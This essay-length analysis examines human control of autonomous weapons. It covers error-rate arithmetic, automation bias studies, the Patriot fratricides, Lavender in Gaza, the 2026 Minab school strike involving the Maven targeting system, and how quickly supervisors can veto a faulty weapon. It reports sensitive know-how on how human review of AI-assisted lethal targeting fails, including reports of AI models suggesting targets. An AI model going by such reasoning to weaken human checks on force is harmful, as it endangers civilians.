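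The standard example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

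These operators were trained, present and able to act, but they faced about 2,000 alarms and did not know which instruments to trust. Time to correction includes the time a person takes to understand the failure, which can be very long in a complicated system. By comparison, the battery in the model would have been empty after 100 seconds.

Autonomous machines can interact in similarly unexpected ways. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) describes a naval test off California in July 2025 in which a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another manufacturer's drone boat ran into the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck. In war, an enemy also looks for such weaknesses and keeps its own systems secret, so no test can cover every combination of systems.

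Calling an accident "inevitable" is a weak claim, because anything with a fixed chance of happening will happen eventually. Normal accident theory's more useful claim is that nobody can reliably calculate the accident rate in advance. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities and the managers the lower ones. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the first, so the engineers were probably closer.

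A rival school, *high reliability theory*, holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology very safely. Its supporters can point to the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre accepts that SUBSAFE worked but thinks it effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in every army to that standard.

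UNIDIR adds that safety always competes with other aims. For example, a commander planning a surprise attack may prefer radio silence to a link that would let someone monitor the weapon and shut it down. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how procurement and software development contribute to military accidents, objects to the scope of both theories as applied to weapons that depend heavily on software. The objection is fair, since an operator can do little about a display designed badly years earlier, but it doesn't undermine Scharre's premise, because badly made software gives a weapon more ways to fail.

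### What a low error rate means

A weapon that errs once in 10,000 encounters with friendly forces would make 100 errors over a million encounters and 300 over three million. Scharre uses this arithmetic to argue that a test result of 99.99% might reassure officials who should still be worried.

The figure of "millions" comes from an official inquiry into the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced roughly 250 mistakes.

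Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Across those 2.5 million possible observations, that is less than one error in a million. The true rate per encounter was higher than one in a million, because many flights never came near a given battery. The Patriots engaged targets only 11 times in the whole campaign, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against their own side. An error rate therefore means little unless the denominator is given with it.

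Scharre's hundreds of errors are best read as the number that could accumulate if nobody changed anything after the first few. People normally would change something, but a crew that could not see the errors or could not reach the weapon would not have the chance.

Even quite accurate software can cause trouble when there are many friendly aircraft. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that the Patriots were defending. If the software had wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 friendly flights, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false.

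### Whether people fail independently

Scharre thinks a mass failure is far less likely with people in control, because people are "idiosyncratic". One person's mistake may kill many people, but thousands of operators are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Military organisations reduce that diversity by training operators from the same manuals, drilling them until they respond alike and giving them the same software. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, crews with that training are likely to accept the label wherever they are. The operator's error then has the same cause as the machine's, so the operator is not an independent safeguard.

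High reliability theory makes the problem worse. According to UNIDIR, organisations with very good safety records recognise that they must reduce human variability to avert errors, but Scharre relies on that variability to prevent mass failures. A force could try to have both by using standard procedures for routine work and explicitly encouraging people to doubt the display when something looks odd, but the two habits conflict.

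Adding a person to the system can create new risks. UNIDIR treats a human in the loop as a form of redundancy, like a skydiver's reserve parachute, and warns that redundancy can cause accidents by making a system harder to understand and by encouraging people to take risks because they expect the backup to catch any mistake. An engineer might accept a less accurate classifier because an officer will check its output, while the officer might check less carefully because engineers have tested the classifier.

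The objection weakens Scharre's argument but doesn't defeat it. People who share a mistaken habit can drop it within hours of hearing about an accident, whereas software repeats an error until someone changes the code or switches it off. Operators also sometimes see things that the display doesn't show. But the benefit of human diversity depends on training and equipment, so an armed force cannot assume it.

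CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, from a US research organisation that works for the military, objects more broadly that the commonly feared risks of autonomous weapons are low in practice, partly because those fears ignore the larger process within which armed forces use weapons. That process can reduce the potential damage. For example, commanders can keep friendly aircraft in agreed corridors so that a faulty battery has fewer of them to attack. But the process can fail along with the weapon. The Defense Science Board found that in Iraq the system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak connections even to its own headquarters.

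### What it costs to stop

Damage potential covers only the harm that a weapon does by firing. People can also die because a defensive weapon does not fire. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened their areas, and the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Shutting down all the batteries after they shot down the first friendly aircraft might have saved the crew of the second, but it would have left troops exposed to any missile that followed.

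Caution about firing on friendly aircraft can also be deadly. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). A rule that made crews slower to fire on aircraft that might be friendly would make this kind of mistake more likely.

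An operator who suspects a fault has to weigh the danger of leaving a faulty battery running against the danger of stopping a healthy one. Suppose that stopping a faulty battery would save four friendly aircrew, while stopping a healthy one would let through a missile that kills 36 people. Stopping then saves lives on average only if the chance of a fault is above 90%. If the fault threatens 36 people and the missile four, the threshold falls to 10%. A supervisor should therefore be quick to stop a battery near a crowded air route and far from any enemy missiles, but slower to stop the same battery under heavy missile attack.

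Scharre recognises this, although his report focuses on the danger of firing. He asks armed forces to consider the risk of not using autonomous weapons, and concedes in a footnote that a weapon that keeps attacking after losing contact with its operators may sometimes pose less risk to friendly forces overall. His case against autonomy is stronger for offensive weapons. If a radar-hunting drone stops because of a false alarm, the enemy usually keeps a radar, which may endanger pilots later but seldom kills anyone within the next minute.

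## Requiring human approval before each attack

An operator who has to approve every attack can refuse the first wrong one before it hurts anybody. Scharre calls this a "natural fail-safe". The phrase makes the protection sound automatic, but it depends on several conditions:

- The operator has information about the target that is independent of the machine's.
- There is enough time to use that information.
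- The operator is willing to refuse.
- The weapon obeys.
- The approval still fits the situation when the weapon arrives.

An armed force can require approval without meeting any of these conditions. Its weapons would still count as semi-autonomous, but they would attack nearly everything they would have attacked without approval.

### What review prevents and what it costs

The arithmetic of review is short:

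*wrong attacks = wrong proposals × share of them approved*

Suppose properly working targeting software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong proposals lets 2 through, and one who catches 20% lets 8 through. Reviewers also refuse some correct proposals, and refusing 5% of the 990 correct ones would lose about 50 valid targets.

| Reviewer | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Valid attacks lost |
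|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses one proposal in ten at random | 9 | 99 |
| Catches 20% of wrong proposals, refuses 5% of valid ones | 8 | About 50 |
| Catches 80% of wrong proposals, refuses 5% of valid ones | 2 | About 50 |

The careful reviewer loses about six valid attacks for each wrong one prevented, and the careless reviewer loses about 25. Whether losing six is acceptable depends on the targets. It matters little if they are parked trucks that the force could hit tomorrow, but if they are missile launchers about to fire, the lost attacks may lead to more deaths than the refusals prevent.

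The careful reviewer refuses about 58 proposals, and about 50 of those refusals are mistakes that let a real target go. Wrong proposals are rare, so even a low rate of false refusals produces more of them than there are errors to catch. A commander who looked into the refusals would find that most were mistaken, and might well tell even this careful reviewer to refuse less often.

Better software can increase the number of wrong attacks if it makes reviewers less careful. In a hypothetical case, engineers halve the wrong proposals from 10 to 5, but reviewers relax so much that they catch only 20% of them instead of 80%. The wrong attacks then rise from 2 to 4. There is evidence that people relax in this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people wrongly followed automated aids significantly more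 often when the aids were constantly highly accurate than when their accuracy varied.

### Checking the machine on its own display

A reviewer who sees only a red symbol and the words "enemy launcher, 94%" cannot refuse wrong proposals at a higher rate than valid ones, because the display looks the same whether the software is right or wrong. Refusing more proposals therefore prevents 99 valid attacks for every wrong one, as in the random row of the table.

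A reviewer improves on the machine only by knowing something that the machine did not use, or by interpreting the same evidence differently. The confidence score helps a little, since a reviewer could refuse every attack scored below 90%, but the reviewer would add nothing if a programmer put the same cut-off into the software.

Raw video gives a reviewer a much better check on the target than the software's label does, because people and image classifiers tend to make different mistakes. But if the software has the wrong coordinates, the video will clearly show the wrong building, and a reviewer who already believes the target is a barracks may mistake the building for one. A second kind of sensor, a call to nearby troops, a list of airline flights or a recent map gives a better check, provided the same mistake has not affected it.

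Adding reviewers helps more when they make different mistakes. If two people each catch 80% of wrong proposals and their misses are unrelated, an average of only 0.4 out of 10 wrong proposals will get past both. If both rely on the same misleading screen and miss the same proposals, 2 will get through. Five levels of approval may therefore catch no more wrong proposals than one.

### Experiments on automation bias

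Even reviewers with good information may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, brought the idea of automation bias into research on military command and control. She studied software that helps people redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, and warned in 2004 that operators who accept a computer's solution may ignore contrary evidence or never look for it. She advised against high levels of automation when decisions are urgent and conditions keep changing, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable in those situations.

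*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents tried to identify aircraft, received advice from what the survey described as either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how much testing and training the adviser was said to have had.

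People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser sounded also affected the answers. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some operators worse reviewers by removing their suspicion before they learn where the software fails.

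A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests there is reason to expect military staff to do such a task differently from the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had said there was none when they defended using the public in their earlier survey. In May 2025 they gave the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

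This is encouraging, but weak evidence about combat. The cadets were volunteers, and the median session lasted 12 minutes, without danger, fatigue or a commander waiting for an answer. They also took the test about two years or more after the civilians, by which time people had become more used to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education explains at least part of the difference, but accept that they cannot prove this with their design.

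Results from other fields are also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

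The review suggests that much of the measured bias comes from people who have no reason to check. Officers have every moral reason to check, but an officer with several hundred proposals to clear before dawn also has an incentive to hurry, much like online workers who earn more by finishing more tasks. These experiments cannot establish what share of wrong proposals a tired officer would catch in a real targeting cell, and the calculation depends on that number.

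### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the interviews, the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

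The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions.

Kahn and colleagues also write, in a footnote citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, that the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. No public record of actual review times settles the question, and practice may have differed between units and from month to month.

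If the officers' account is right, the check was too narrow as well as too short. At an error rate of 10%, a thousand proposals would include a hundred people wrongly marked as militants. Checking the target's sex would catch the women among them but none of the men, however long the reviewer spent on it. If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, part of the responsibility moves from the reviewers to the commanders. It is hard to call deaths unsanctioned when they result from an error rate that commanders knew about and accepted, whether or not those deaths were lawful.

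But time limits what a reviewer can find. One person who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 proposals finishes in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes 167 hours, which would fill an eight-hour shift for 21 people. Armed forces buy targeting software partly to avoid needing those people. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a program called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the output is the same, each of the 20 is responsible for a hundred times as many targets as a member of the older cell was. Some of the work the software eliminated was drudgery, but some of it was presumably people examining targets.

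### The Minab school strike

Maven was also central to a dispute over the American campaign against Iran in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

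In July the US government had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported, although a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published the results.

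The accounts agree that American records wrongly listed the site as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which it had once been. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. But Central Command took the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the sources in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

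An intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the people who chose the targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that staff had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for preparing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

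Much less is established about the part that AI played. Senior officials have said that the Pentagon used Maven in the campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had picked out the school. No published official finding answers them, and the press accounts rest on unnamed sources who stress different things:

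- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people had put the compound on a target list long before the war, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.
- Bloomberg's sources, whose account EconoTimes relays, said that Maven took the outdated entry and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.
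- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but "does not directly create targets". The Decoder, by contrast, credits Claude inside Maven with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Albergotti's and Bloomberg's accounts are compatible. People could have made the original error, software could have carried it into a list of recommendations, and other people could then have approved it. None of these reports describes the software ordering or launching the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said that a person made the final decision, but that was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

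On this evidence, people approved the attack but failed to catch the mistake. Military experts Albergotti interviewed said reviewers would have removed the building from the list had they known it was a school, so the commanders probably approved the attack without intending to hit one. Reviewers usually look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so a lack of time at the final decision does not explain the failure well. But a reviewer with an outdated file and a current photograph would see buildings inside a compound that was listed as military. Only someone who compared the photograph with an older one would have seen the significance of the new wall. An internet search would have been an independent check, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

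The strike doesn't show that AI made the mistake, since officers working with paper files from the same database could have made it too. Speed may still have contributed. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) holds the military responsible as an institution and treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

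Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven that let it reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and also reports more use of public sources. Maven still cannot correct errors in the military's main databases by itself. The public sources are probably the most useful change, because they can contradict the official record. More flags will help less if staff are allowed to dismiss them, as they reportedly did before Minab. A rule that blocks a strike until every warning is resolved would be a stronger safeguard, but it would slow attacks.

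Minab is one famous strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI-assisted targeting in Somalia more broadly and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which rose in that period. The rise does not prove that the software was the cause, because the number and kind of strikes can change for other reasons, but it is a reason not to assume that people working with software will automatically be more careful than people were before.

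### After the operator decides

The weapon must be unable to fire without the operator's approval. This is probably the easiest of the conditions to meet. A lock between the approval button and the launcher has only a few states, so engineers can test it far more completely than a program that has to recognise tanks in any weather. Like a stop command, the lock should be separate from the software that proposes the targets. The operator also has to be able to approve each target separately. If one click releases a list of 50 targets, the operator cannot approve 49 and refuse the other.

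An approval can also go out of date. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, and the operator approved the scene as it was at launch. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each minute that civilians arrive at the target. The chance that they have arrived is about 5% after five minutes and about 50% after 68. A commander can reduce this risk by choosing an isolated target or an hour when people stay away. An approval is more likely to go out of date when the target is a moving vehicle, which may be somewhere else by the time the missile arrives.

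People can sometimes correct an attack after launch. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E, a two-seat strike aircraft, released a weapon and then diverted it from a church. Supporters of human control are right to use this as one of the clearest examples of human judgment preventing harm, but it is not really an argument for approval beforehand, because the crew spared the church by watching and steering the weapon after its release. They could have complied fully with a rule that required only prior approval and still hit the church.

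To get the same protection, a force has to keep a working link to the weapon and a person paying attention to it until the last moments. Enemy jamming and large numbers of weapons in the air at once make that difficult.

### Petrov and the platoon

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false missile warning of 1983, is the best single example of why a person should approve a machine's conclusion before force is used. Petrov thought so small a first strike was implausible, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed its warning. The system could not account for any of this. Programmers could have added a rule about small attacks afterwards, but only once someone had thought of it.

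Petrov's case is limited evidence about requiring human approval. His job was to report warnings to his superiors, not to approve an attack, so others might still have stopped a retaliation if he had reported this warning as genuine. The case is also well known because he was right. He later said he was far from certain that night, and another officer with the same doubts might have followed procedure and reported an attack. One success is not enough to estimate how often officers would do what he did.

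Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* gives the strongest reply to stories of this kind. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat, because bias, exhaustion and stress distort what people perceive and how they act. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have, and he would require humans to certify the weapons rather than control them.

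Heller is right about soldiers, but his comparison matters most when the choice is between a person and a machine. Under an approval rule, the person reviews each attack the machine proposes, so a wrong attack happens only if both are wrong. A biased, frightened reviewer who can only say yes or no may refuse many valid targets, but cannot cause more wrong attacks than the software proposed.

That protection disappears if the operator can also start attacks that the machine advises against. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, according to Kahn and colleagues. Requiring both the operator and the machine to agree would avoid this problem, but it would also prevent attacks on valid targets that only one of them recognised.

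*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts a human error from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

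No software chose that target. Several sources of information all agreed, and the person in charge took responsibility at once. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy in a moving shape, and a second team told where to look is more likely to agree with the first. Ramos does not say whether this happened, but it would explain how so many sources agreed and were wrong.

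Even so, Ramos wants people to keep making the lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks that more data and computing power will not give a machine the judgment to tell which. This is a reasonable worry about present systems, but human judgment failed on the ridge, so his own experience does little to support it.

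He suggests, more usefully, that AI could have combined the sensor feeds that day and flagged contradictions between them, leaving the decision to him. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the machine checks the person. It still has to meet the same condition, since software that had only the radio intercepts and the snipers' reports would probably have reached the same conclusion as everybody else.

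## Letting the weapon fire unless a human stops it

A supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless its supervisor stops it. This helps when a rocket is seconds away from a crowded barracks, because the defence does not have to wait for a person to react. But if the weapon has picked the wrong target, a supervisor who reacts too slowly will fail to stop the attack.

A veto may come in time to cancel an attack, or only in time to prevent the next one. An active protection system, which shoots down rockets fired at a tank, rarely leaves the crew time to cancel a shot. A rocket launched from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds, too soon for any crew to assess it. But a crew that sees the system fire at a bird can switch it off before it fires again.

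### Where the time goes

Time to correction, which largely determines how much damage a faulty weapon can do, is the sum of five delays:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + sending the command + the weapon's response*

Suppose a battery suddenly starts launching a missile at a wrong target every 5 seconds. Each missile takes 12 seconds to arrive. The supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice, 10 to understand what is happening and 3 to decide. The command to stop takes 1 second to reach the launcher, which takes another second to stop firing. After those 18 seconds, the battery has launched four missiles, and two of them are still in the air.

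Those two may be impossible to stop, since only some missiles accept an abort command after launch. The outcome also depends on what alerts the supervisor. If the launches look normal and the supervisor notices the mistake only at the first impact, the 18 seconds begin 12 seconds later, and the battery launches six missiles before it stops.

| What alerts the supervisor | Wrong targets hit if missiles cannot be aborted | Wrong targets hit if they can |
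|---|---|---|
| The first launch | 4 | 2 |
| The first impact | 6 | 4 |

A faster radio would not help this supervisor, because the battery would launch the same four missiles even if the command arrived instantly. Halving the time the supervisor needs to understand the problem would prevent one of those launches. Human delays are usually longer than electronic ones and vary much more.

### Noticing a rare fault

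People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators were missing submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long people could stay alert on watch. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented most of the decline.

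Later research mostly supports Mackworth. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) pooled 42 studies and found a real decline, though its size depended heavily on the task. *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) questions whether people become worse at telling a signal from its background, and suggests that they may instead grow more reluctant to respond or let their attention wander. Either way, the supervisor misses the fault, and a friendly pilot in front of the battery is in the same danger.

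People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A very reliable weapon makes mistakes even less often than that, so improving its reliability can make its supervisor worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

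*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found a partial exception. When people could take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests they had simply got into the habit of pressing "nothing there". This is less reassuring about weapons, because a supervisor often cannot take back a missile and doing nothing is an easier habit to acquire than pressing a key.

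These laboratory tasks are duller than most control rooms. Mary Cummings, whose work on missile operators helped bring automation bias into military research, tested a task closer to the real job in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Thirty people each supervised simulated drones for four hours with little to do. The best performer paid the most attention, but some others did nearly as well while distracted about 30% of the time. A distracted supervisor may manage if the software alerts them when something important happens. But software that has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile will not alert them to the mistake, so they will easily notice the battery firing but may not realize that the target is friendly.

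### Understanding what has gone wrong

The operators at Three Mile Island noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, yet took over two hours to find the stuck-open valve. High temperatures in the pipe beyond it could have revealed the problem, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, and the operators attributed the heat to that leak. Meanwhile, they cut back the emergency cooling water because a misleading gauge made it seem that the system had too much. A supervisor who had recently come in eventually suggested closing a backup valve. Scharre thinks it is improper to call the operators' wrong actions human error, since they were using the best information they had.

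A misbehaving weapon is usually easier to deal with than a reactor. At Three Mile Island, the core kept producing heat after the nuclear reaction had stopped, so the operators had to find the right remedy. The supervisor of a misbehaving battery can often press "stop" first and diagnose the fault later. If no enemy is attacking, the supervisor only has to notice that something looks wrong, which may take seconds. Under missile attack, a needless stop can kill people, so the supervisor has to know whether the battery is at fault. The delays at Three Mile Island are most relevant in that situation.

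The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is an even clearer example of people noticing a problem without understanding their situation. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. According to Scharre, the pilots correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings 11 seconds later, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then put it into a stall and kept misreading what it was doing. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disengaged, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation whose workings the crew could not see.

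*Mode confusion* is an operator's mistaken belief about which control setting a system is in. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the value they entered meant 3,300 feet a minute, a far steeper descent.

A weapon with both an approval mode and an automatic mode can lead to the same mistake. Supervisors who believe the battery needs their approval to fire see no need to hurry, and may assume it won't fire if they do nothing. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, too, the crew apparently didn't expect the launchers to fire when they did.

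The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses this danger by requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand. A display might, for example, show which actions the operator has to perform and "which actions the system will perform". It must also give clear feedback on the weapon's status. These requirements are sensible, but even an accurate display does little to help an operator who stopped reading it hours ago.

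### Deciding and stepping in

Many of the best measurements of how long people take to intervene come from automated driving. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when they held a phone or looked at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already taken over once.

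Most of those experiments put drivers under pressure, but in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take control in their own time. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and the paper advises designing for that whole range rather than for the average driver. Drivers who are holding the wheel may still not have full control of the car. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers could take around 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over.

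The driving figures are probably optimistic for a weapon fault that nobody has flagged, because a driver often gets an alarm and can see the road, while the weapon's supervisor has to begin by doubting the display. They may be pessimistic for a fault that sets off a clear alarm, because pressing a stop button is simpler than steering through traffic.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a human supervisor can do little to prevent an accident if they aren't paying attention. A test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A safety driver was nominally supervising the car throughout and was supposed to take over when necessary, but was looking down until about one second before the impact.

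### When a veto is real

Scharre writes that a steering wheel and a brake add real safety to a slow self-driving car with an attentive person behind the wheel. In dense traffic at highway speed, particularly if that person is not paying attention, the same controls give only "the illusion of control". The hardware alone therefore doesn't show whether a person can really veto what the machine does.

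A supervisor can stop the first strike on a wrong target only if the weapon gives more warning than the supervisor needs to respond. If the battery in the example displayed each target for 10 seconds before firing, a supervisor who takes 18 seconds would be too late. A 30-second warning would be enough on an ordinary day, though perhaps not at the end of a long shift. The warning has to allow for slow responses, because one set to the median response time would be too short half the time.

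Stopping a series of attacks is easier. The supervisor has to interrupt the weapon before it does more harm than the commander is prepared to accept, so a slow-firing battery leaves much more time than a fast-firing one. The supervisor also needs evidence that something is wrong, permission to stop the weapon without first calling headquarters, and a stop command that does not depend on the failed software.

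The directive's definition of a supervised weapon implies such a time limit, since operators must be able to prevent unacceptable damage, but it gives no number. An armed force could find the number for each weapon by inserting simulated faults into exercises without warning and timing how quickly the crew stops the weapon. Crews who expect a fault will react faster than they would in service, so an announced test would be much less informative. If crews usually stop the weapon too late in surprise tests, their veto is nominal, even if the manual requires human supervision.

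### Why supervised weapons mostly guard crews and bases

By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised autonomous mode, according to *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) by CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's report. These weapons included air and missile defences and the active protection systems on ground vehicles. Armed forces used them quite narrowly, to protect fixed sites and vehicles with people inside from rockets and missiles that arrive too fast or in too large a number for operators to deal with one by one.

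The people who supervise a ship's guns are on board, which makes their veto stronger. The stop command can travel along a cable, which an enemy cannot jam by radio. If the software ignores the command, the crew can physically disable the weapon, as CNAS points out. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes a simple example on US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, where a key in a physical switch can prevent the ship's weapons from firing. Cutting the power works even when nobody understands the fault, which removes most of the delay that the operators at Three Mile Island faced.

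Nearby supervisors can also compare the display with the world outside. They can hear the gun fire, look at the sky and ask the lookout what is there. And they are likely to take the job seriously, because their own lives depend on the weapon firing at real missiles.

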